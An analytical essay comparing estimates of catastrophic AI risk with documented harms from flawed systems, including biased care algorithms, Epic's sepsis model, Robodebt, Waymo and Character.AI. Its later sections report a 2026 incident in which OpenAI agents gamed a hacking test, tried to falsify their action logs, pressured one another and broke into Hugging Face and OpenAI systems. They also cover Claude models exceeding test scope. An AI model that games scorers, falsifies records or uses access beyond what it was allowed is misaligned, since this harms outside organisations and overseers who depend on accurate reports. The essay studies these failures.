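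None of the six premises includes the claim that the AI is sentient, so being sure that machines cannot feel is no reason to give any of them a lower probability. Consciousness comes up only under premise 6, where Carlsmith mentions that someone might be more hopeful about a future run by AI systems if the systems were conscious and enjoyed their existence. If anything, this would make the outcome less catastrophic.

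### What multiplying does to a probability

A long list of conditions can make almost anything look improbable. People hesitate to give any claim a probability above 90 percent, and ten claims at 90 percent multiply to 35 percent. Carlsmith checked for this effect by compressing his argument into three premises, to which he assigned 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent, although he admitted that by then he was used to thinking about the original six.

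It is also hard to judge a later premise while fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose somebody gives a 50 percent chance that a company releases a misaligned system and a 30 percent chance that nobody stops it, for a combined chance of 15 percent. But if a company has released such a system, competition is probably fierce and inspectors weak, which would make the system harder to stop. If the second figure should be 60 percent, the combined chance is 30 percent.

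Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's conditions also leaves out catastrophes that power-seeking systems could cause without meeting all of them. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

The opposite mistake is to leave out a condition that matters. To disempower humanity permanently, AI systems would probably need power stations and chip factories that keep running without human cooperation. If an estimate of 5 percent leaves out this condition, and the condition has a one in two chance of being met, the estimate should fall to 2.5 percent. But the estimator may have already allowed for it when putting premise 5 at 40 percent, in which case halving the estimate would count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith also worried more generally that detailed pictures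 of the future usually turn out wrong in ways nobody discussed beforehand.

### Whether a capable AI would seek power

The evidence is most disputed for premises 3 and 4. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) read the literature, interviewed six researchers and compiled a database of examples. She concluded that the evidence was concerning but inconclusive. All six interviewees worked on existential risk, so the interviews did not include sceptics.

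Hadshar found strong evidence for *specification gaming*, in which a system meets the letter of its objective in a way that defeats the purpose. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of racing, the program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire while it collected points. In another experiment she reports, more capable programs strayed further from what their designers wanted when the stated goal was faulty, sometimes quite suddenly. But none of the known cases was catastrophic.

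The evidence was thinner for *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one afterwards. Hadshar found good theoretical arguments for power-seeking by misaligned AI, but no public example of it. That last finding is now three years old and predates the break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. They fell far short of disempowering humanity, but they are closer to what the theory predicts than a boat going in circles is.

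The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theory itself is too weak. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, but he rejects what people often infer from this, that many AI systems will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To pursue power that far, an AI would have to care so little about humans that it would accept their permanent disempowerment.

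A slightly misaligned AI, such as one that cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea, has a goal nobody wanted but no reason to overthrow anybody. Thorstad also doubts stories in which an AI takes an instruction literally, such as Stuart Russell's, where a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. He put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

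Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. The best-known theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, shows that keeping options open is the best move for most possible goals. For example, suppose an AI can either shut down or enter a room with two positions and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes from best to worst. Entering the room leads to the top-ranked outcome in four of them, so an AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably avoid being shut down.

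Thorstad responds by adding a place called Dreamland, which the AI can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has seven harmless positions, such as counting different sheep, there are now ten outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland in 70 percent of the rankings. If counting rankings predicts behaviour, engineers can make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. But if a clever AI would see the seven positions as much the same, counting rankings does not predict what it will do, which undermines the argument about shutdown too. Nor does anyone pick an AI's goals at random. Thorstad would help an old lady across the road, and the many possible ways of robbing or blackmailing her do not make him more likely to try one.

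This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. Training does push goals in a particular direction, but it is disputed whether it pushes them far enough towards caring about humans. GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence that it does, because the model only described the right behaviour in a conversation, with nothing at stake. Carlsmith had already argued that understanding does not by itself bring good aims, since a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

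Thorstad also asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. He looks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power, but premise 4 requires only that some of the systems in use do so. With companies running thousands of differently trained systems, a few power-seeking ones might be enough if the others and their human operators cannot contain them.

A conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. A reader whom Thorstad convinces could reasonably halve the probabilities of premises 3 and 4, which would lower Carlsmith's estimate from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent. Lowering it to zero would require a positive reason to believe that capable systems will be safe.

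### Which premises divide the two sides

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made between 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and, where the conclusions contradicted each other, looked for the premises behind the disagreement.

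About 40 percent of these root disagreements were over what causes what, and another 26 percent were over forecasts. Only 19 percent concerned present facts, although facts made up 39 percent of the premises. Values accounted for 11 percent. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Still, Koçak and colleagues report that the disagreements in an earlier project were also mainly about causes and forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that project, in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants debated the question in the spring of 2023 and ended with little agreement.

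The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether people can keep control of AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can fix faults as they appear, and he expects good AI systems to hold off bad ones, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century while the system rewrote itself, with no second chance if they failed.

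The break-outs of 2026 do not settle this disagreement. LeCun could point out that both companies noticed and responded, which is how gradual correction is supposed to work. Yampolskiy could answer that the models were still weak enough to catch. They would learn more from seeing whether such incidents become rarer or harder to detect as models improve.

The two men disagree about speed and about whether people can recover from mistakes. This dispute does not depend on sentience either, because evidence on both points would matter just as much if no AI system felt anything.

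### What the numbers can support

Small changes in the wording of a question can change forecasts a lot. In the 2024 survey on subjective experience, AI researchers asked for the year by which the probability of AI with subjective experience would reach 90 percent gave a median of 2100. Those asked for the probability by 2100 gave 70 percent. Respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made their forecasts too early.

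A report published with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) misreported a forecast by presenting 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was the experts' prediction of what share of their panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described events. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

The estimates depend at least as much on who answers. At a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the audience's median answer before the talks was in the range of 40 to 60 percent. Researchers had given 5 percent on a slightly different version of the question. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Caviola and Saad likewise warn that their sample probably has too many people who take digital minds seriously. Dreksler and colleagues avoided some of this bias by not revealing the topic in their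 invitations, but only 6.2 percent of the researchers they invited took part. Carlsmith says that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for concern about AI, and that this probably affects his judgment. The same caution applies to Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade, since he works on the problem full time.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave language models the 2023 survey question word for word. Models learn from what people have written, including a great deal about this subject, so their 10 percent estimate reflects the human debate more than it adds an independent opinion.

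Gold pointed out that nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Predictions of AI progress do have a track record, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three standard tests. Experts also disagree widely about what AI will do next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at only 30 percent.

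On the 2026 panel, experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe rose from 2 percent when they assumed slow AI progress to 10 percent when they assumed rapid progress. If they also underestimate the pace of progress, their overall estimate will be too low by their own reasoning. This conclusion depends on the link these experts draw between speed and danger. An error about progress does not by itself imply an error about catastrophe, because a more capable AI could also be well controlled.

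A standards committee cannot determine from these numbers whether the right figure is 0.5 percent or 10 percent. But the numbers do make it hard to claim that informed people consider the danger negligible or disaster the likely outcome. Comparisons within one group of respondents are more useful than the absolute figures, because someone whose answers are all too high or too low makes the same error on both sides of the comparison. The experts in the Delphi study lowered their estimate of the five-year risk from misalignment from about 17 percent to 9 percent when they assumed that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those precautions vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The experts therefore expect precautions to help, but a committee still has to work out which ones to require.

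## How poorly designed systems cause harm

No AI has yet caused the kind of catastrophe those surveys asked about, so experts can only guess which precautions would prevent one. Poorly designed systems, by contrast, have been hurting people for years, and courts, regulators and medical researchers have investigated many of the failures. A committee can study such a failure and identify the check that would have caught it. Developers introduce some faults when they choose what a system should predict or when they test it. Other faults appear later, when an office lets the system make decisions that people cannot effectively challenge, when the system is used in conditions its designers did not plan for, or when its users are more vulnerable than the designers assumed.

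### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems offer extra help to the patients who are likely to need the most care. Places are limited, so an algorithm ranks the patients. Future need is hard to measure, but treatments are billed, so many of these algorithms use a patient's past spending to predict future spending and rank the patients with the highest predicted costs first.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a widely used algorithm that ranked patients for extra help by their predicted healthcare costs. The algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than White patients who were just as ill, because health systems had spent less on them. Suppose two men both have diabetes and failing kidneys. One has good insurance and sees a specialist every month, so his care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work and sees a doctor only twice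 a year, so his care costs $4,000. An accurate forecast of costs would rank the first man far above the second, even though the second may well need the help more.

With a better target, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, according to the summary of the study in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues examined a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The exact figures may therefore not hold elsewhere, but other health systems also used cost as a stand-in for need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* puts the number of patients exposed to the resulting disparities in the tens of millions.

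Better data would not have solved this, because a program that predicts costs more accurately also reproduces the gap in spending more faithfully. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validation check would have cleared the model, since cost is easy to measure reliably and does track how much care people use. Finding the fault required asking whether cost was a fair substitute for need among people with unequal access to doctors. That takes knowledge of how patients get care, which the data scientists may not have had, and the clinicians who did have it may not have known what the score was predicting.

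Obermeyer and colleagues then built a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. Other researchers turned the lesson into checklists that developers can use to judge whether their prediction target is a suitable proxy. Progress after that was slower. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that health systems still had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking their models for bias.

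### An alarm that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies many hospitals with electronic records, offers a model that scans those records for early signs of sepsis. The first version weighted and combined a patient's age, laboratory results, medication and similar data into a score, and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold.

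*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues, tested a version of the model on admitted patients. The model identified 33 percent of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. If a hospital admitted 1,000 patients and 70 developed sepsis, a model with those rates would catch about 23 cases and miss 47. It would also raise about 170 false alarms, each of which would take a nurse or doctor away from another patient.

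Researchers often grade models like Epic's by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own tests at three sites, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies, with more than 900,000 cases in total, and found 0.65. Almost all of the variation among the results came from real differences between the settings rather than chance. A hospital therefore could not rely on any average, including the pooled one, to predict how well the model would work on its own wards.

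The alerts went live without a trial run on each hospital's own patients, a step hospitals commonly skip. A trial costs little compared with most medical testing, because a hospital can run the model on its records without showing alerts to staff and count how often the model would have been right.

These studies measured the model's accuracy and did not count deaths. Doctors also look for sepsis themselves, so they may catch cases the model misses. The damage depends on how much the staff trust the model. A nurse who takes the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is fine may wait too long, which is the misplaced trust that Bundy warned about. After nine false alarms in a row, a nurse may ignore the tenth alert even if it is real.

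Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92, a big improvement. But performance varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were still false, partly because sepsis is uncommon enough that even a good model flags many patients without it for each one who has it. The researchers advised hospitals to test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

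### Debts that nobody owed

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their income. The scheme compared the tax office's record of a person's income for the whole year with the income that person had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight while on benefits. To do this, it divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

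Robodebt's income averaging only works for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then goes back to university, earns nothing and claims benefits. She reports her income correctly every time. Her tax record shows A$13,000, which averages out at A$500 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and the scheme sends her a debt notice. An expert who examined the method for the later inquiry wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed, because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

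Australia's Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Australian Senate committee report that called for a public inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, most of them already poor, for almost A$752 million, or nearly A$2,000 each, often through private debt collectors. The Robodebt Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

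People could appeal their debts, and many who did won. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, but each successful appeal corrected only one debt, and the government kept using the method on everyone else. Appeals can check an automated system only if someone looks for the same error in all the other cases and has the power to stop the program. The government also failed to make sure the method was legal before the first notice went out. The scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

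The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it running until November 2019. A federal court found averaging unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut the affected debts to zero, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". The commission made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. SBS reported that Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and proposed higher welfare payments instead. Welfare groups welcomed the proposal, but one insisted that victims should still get compensation.

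Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and many people would not call it AI. Anybody with a set of payslips could see what the scheme had got wrong, but it still took four years to stop it. A person who gets a debt notice from a machine-learning model with thousands of inputs has much less information for working out whether the model made a mistake.

### Driverless cars in closed lanes

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless cars. Software steers them using what their sensors detect, such as signs, cones and other vehicles. In April 2026 the cars started driving into closed freeway lanes. One car in Phoenix passed a ramp closure sign and entered a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events the next day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the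 company filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Four weeks later, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between the cones of a lane closure.

Waymo gave two causes, which The Washington Times (2026) quoted from the regulator's report. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone, and at other times it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For instance, a car might swerve between the cones to avoid a merging truck. Better cameras could help with the first problem but not the second, where the software has ranked two dangers in the wrong order.

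Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. It returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. The update did not solve the problem. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on another freeway, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

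On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. At the end of November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and its only remedy so far for the problem with closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways.

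These incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but they showed a hazard, mainly to road workers, that regulators acted on. Paoletto (2026) explained in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo expands into new areas in steps, testing its cars on closed courses and then on public roads. But Waymo does not seem to have put the repair through a demanding test. Road crews close lanes in many ways, so a car that now handles the Phoenix ramps may still fail at a different arrangement of cones at night. California now requires such a test before the cars can return, and Waymo has to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

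When a human driver misreads a sign, the drivers behind usually don't, but Waymo's cars share software, so every car with the same fault is likely to make the same error in the same place. This may be why the cars entered closures in groups of three, five and seven. Sharing software also means that a good repair can reach the whole fleet within days.

### Chatbots and vulnerable teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including ones they design themselves. It had more than 20 million monthly users, many of them young. Several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

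These are claims in lawsuits, and causation is hard to establish in any single case. Unhappy teenagers may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, so some users would have been in danger whether or not the product made things worse. But their vulnerability is also a reason to design for them. If only one user in 10,000 goes through a suicidal crisis in a given month, a product with 20 million users has 2,000 such users, and the company can be certain that at least one of them will use it today.

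A chatbot's behavior in such a conversation is partly a design choice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes a test in which researchers gave four models 368 prompts about companionship. They looked for replies that deepen the user's attachment, such as agreeing with users when they are wrong or drawing them away from other people, and for replies that set limits, such as suggesting that the user talk to a human. Replies that deepened attachment were more common overall, but the balance differed between developers. If one developer can build a model that sets limits more often, others presumably can too.

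The same report describes a study of more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with the companion app Replika. Some of the chatbots abused users, while others encouraged or went along with self-harm. The researchers also found that users accepted harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or depend on the chatbot. Most AI safety frameworks would miss this, because they check single answers for false or offensive content. A reply like "I'm the only one who really understands you" passes such a check, but it can harm a lonely fifteen-year-old who reads similar messages every night for months.

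In a court filing of 14 October 2026, dozens of state attorneys general alleged that the company behind Character.AI had marketed it as harmless entertainment while knowing that it posed serious safety risks. They wanted any buyer to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). These demands suggest they thought the company had failed to find out which users were children and to make sure the product was safe for them before they joined.

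The company had filed for bankruptcy two days earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reported that it blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits, and attention from regulators. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that the families were right. The company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bid in December was a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. Families who won in court might have to share what is left with the other creditors, which is a weakness in relying on lawsuits to make products safe. The company also announced that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer.

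### Why incident counts do not measure harm

The most widely cited figure on the overall harm from such systems comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and had fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that searches the news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

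These are counts of reports, and one report can cover almost any amount of harm. All of Robodebt, with its 433,000 victims, could be a single entry, and so could a chatbot's offensive post that the company deleted within hours. Near misses like the ones on the freeways also count. The total could therefore rise in a year when the harm fell.

Many harms are also never reported. A Black patient placed too far down the list had no way of knowing that an algorithm was responsible, and only researchers with access to the hospital's data found out. The AI Incident Database's editors rely on submissions, often from journalists, so the entries lean towards English-language news and conspicuous events such as a chatbot praising Hitler, which newspapers report much faster than a biased score in a billing department.

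The counts also mix badly designed systems with well-functioning ones that criminals misuse. Stanford HAI gives three examples from 2025. The first involved a design fault: Elon Musk's company xAI relaxed the safety filters of its chatbot Grok, which then produced antisemitic messages. In the second, swindlers used fake videos to pose as a Chinese actor, and in the third, swindlers used AI tools to clone the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. The tools in these two cases worked as their makers intended, so the better testing that would have helped in the sepsis case would not have prevented the fraud.

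A count of incidents doesn't show how often AI use goes wrong unless one also knows how much people use AI. The count rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025, but if use doubled over the same period, each use became safer on average. A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey gives a rough idea of the rate. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8 percent in both years. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, so incidents may be becoming concentrated in certain firms. Counts for past years can also rise, because the database's editors keep adding older cases (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

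The rising yearly totals are good evidence that more people are noticing and reporting problems with AI. But to compare the harm with the danger of a catastrophe, a committee would need to know how many people were affected, out of how many, and how badly, which the totals don't show. The documented cases provide some of this information.

### What better design changes

Despite these five failures, a large Swedish trial suggests that AI can be reliable enough for serious work. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading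 work by 44 percent.

Screening can find slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, so a fall in the cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings is a better sign of success than the number of tumours found. These cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

The sepsis model and the mammography system both search medical data for signs of disease. The Swedish researchers compared the mammography system with existing practice on ordinary patients, and measured cancers directly. Many American hospitals switched on the sepsis model without testing it on their own patients. Testing may not explain the different results, because sepsis may be harder to detect than a tumour on an X-ray.

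The corrected versions of the failed systems are better evidence, because they still used algorithms for the same task. Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the care algorithm predicted, which more than doubled the share of Black patients among those it would select. Epic rebuilt its model, and its score rose from about 0.65 to at least 0.82, although the two scores came from different hospitals.

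Waymo's cars have driven into construction zones, but they seem to be much safer than human drivers overall. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. It also found a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but a moderate bias would not explain a difference this large.

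An average like this can hide a danger to a small group. A lower crash rate on city streets doesn't protect road workers, who spend their days behind traffic cones. The 82 percent figure also combines all driverless miles, so it doesn't show how the cars perform on freeways, where Waymo offered rides in only five areas. California's order took account of both facts by keeping the cars off freeways until Waymo could show that it had fixed the fault, while letting them continue to run on city streets.

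## When a design fault and misalignment are the same fault

The algorithm ranked patients by cost because cost is easier to measure than need. People who fear misaligned AI often say it arises in much the same way, when designers reward a system for something they can measure and the system gets it in a way they never wanted. If the two dangers share this cause, some of the work on present harms also reduces the larger danger. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers while trying to pass a test, and the investigations that followed show in detail how much the two dangers have in common.

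### How a measurable goal goes wrong

Specification gaming starts when designers want something they can't measure directly. Suppose a phone company wants a program that solves customers' problems. The company has no record of whether a problem is solved, but customers who still have one usually write again within days, so the designers reward the program for every complaint that stays closed for a week. The program can choose among only twenty stock replies, and one of them asks the customer to restart the router and write again if it still fails after ten days. Complaints that get this reply stay closed for a week whether or not the router works. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so the program soon sends this reply to everybody.

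Suppose the company gives the same reward to a system that can also change customers' account settings. This system may learn to switch off customers' contact forms, because those customers then never write again. The designers have made the same mistake both times, but the first program annoys people and the second cuts them off from help, including someone who can't call an ambulance because his phone line is dead.

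The boat that drove in circles for points was as limited as the first program. It could only steer inside a game, so the worst it could do was lose a race. Like the boat, the care algorithm had a bad substitute goal, but it could do even less, since it only predicted costs and did not search for loopholes.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents the boat as an early case of *reward hacking*, which the company's current models also do. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original, by feeding inputs to a hidden copy and checking whether the outputs matched. The agent instead found a flaw in the test setup, fetched the original and handed in a copy. This earned a high reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

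### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it left out safeguards that its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents' instructions were to use only the intended weakness, with a warning that they would fail if they got the flag another way. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

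Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the weakness gives no way to reach the flag. On 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks left a request for help in a storage service that all the agents shared. Others found it, and within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages there. About 1,200 eventually took part.

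The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned them a perfect score, because OpenAI's scoring program checked nothing else. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to make a cheat look like an honest solution. Some tried to falsify the records of their actions. Others turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

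About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, and over the next six days agents broke further into OpenAI's research network until they had full control of a cluster of computers there. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and none of these actions had raised their scores.

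### What the investigators blame

OpenAI gives four causes. The models tended to cheat for reward, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels, and adopted one another's goals. METR also blames the impossible tasks, and OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

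OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents broke in. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to steal. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, since many were already sure that no honest solution existed. On METR's reading, this was almost pure specification gaming, because the agents had the right answer and attacked a company to make their method look better to an examiner that didn't exist.

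Both investigations found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive humans. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and when they discussed faking their records, they had the automated scorer in mind. But they knew they were breaking the rules. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because of the goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the break-in "clearly unethical".

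This knowledge separates the agents from the boat, which had only the points to indicate what its designers wanted. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described AI systems that were aware that cheating went against their users' intentions and cheated anyway. Clearer instructions alone are therefore unlikely to prevent cheating. The ExploitGym instructions were clear, and the agents went to great trouble to look as if they had followed them.

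The habit seems to have come from training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds when a task was broken. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no function for that. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and got its reward. This kind of probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. METR could not check this explanation, because it had agreed with OpenAI that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but the explanation is easier to believe because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

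### How much ordinary engineering would have helped

OpenAI's system was both poorly designed and misaligned. The company had set impossible tasks, rewarded cheating and left its monitoring software off, which led a group of agents to pursue an aim nobody had given them. The kind of engineering Winfield called dull would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring software, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the standing instructions and controls from OpenAI's products reduced the models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

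But repairing the test would leave the habit in the model, and people often give agents impossible tasks without realising it. If somebody asks an agent to book two seats on a flight that has sold out, it should say so. An agent with the habits of those in the incident might instead look for a way into the airline's booking system. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising broken tasks and for asking or stopping when they find one. That changes what the system aims at, much as Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the care algorithm predicted.

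Greater ability made the same habit far more damaging. A weaker agent with an impossible task would also have tried to cheat, but it would have got stuck inside its test environment. These agents found flaws that nobody knew about, combined them and told one another what worked. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done some of this alone. The attack also needed only a small minority of agents, which is all that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 that joined the exchange were probably no more than 6 percent.

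The incident only partly fits the theory of power-seeking. The agents collected passwords and access that would have been useful for almost any purpose, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the theory also predicts that an agent will protect its own chance of success, and some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. Several of them thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and some agreed only after other agents pressured them.

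METR had documented dozens more incidents like this one across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But two sets of cases involving Claude show that a design fault and misalignment do not always occur together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. Their instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. If a model attacks a real company because it was told the company was a simulated target, most of the fault lies with whoever set up the test.

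The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a different hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, an accidental connection can't explain those runs. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

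### A test with an easy way out

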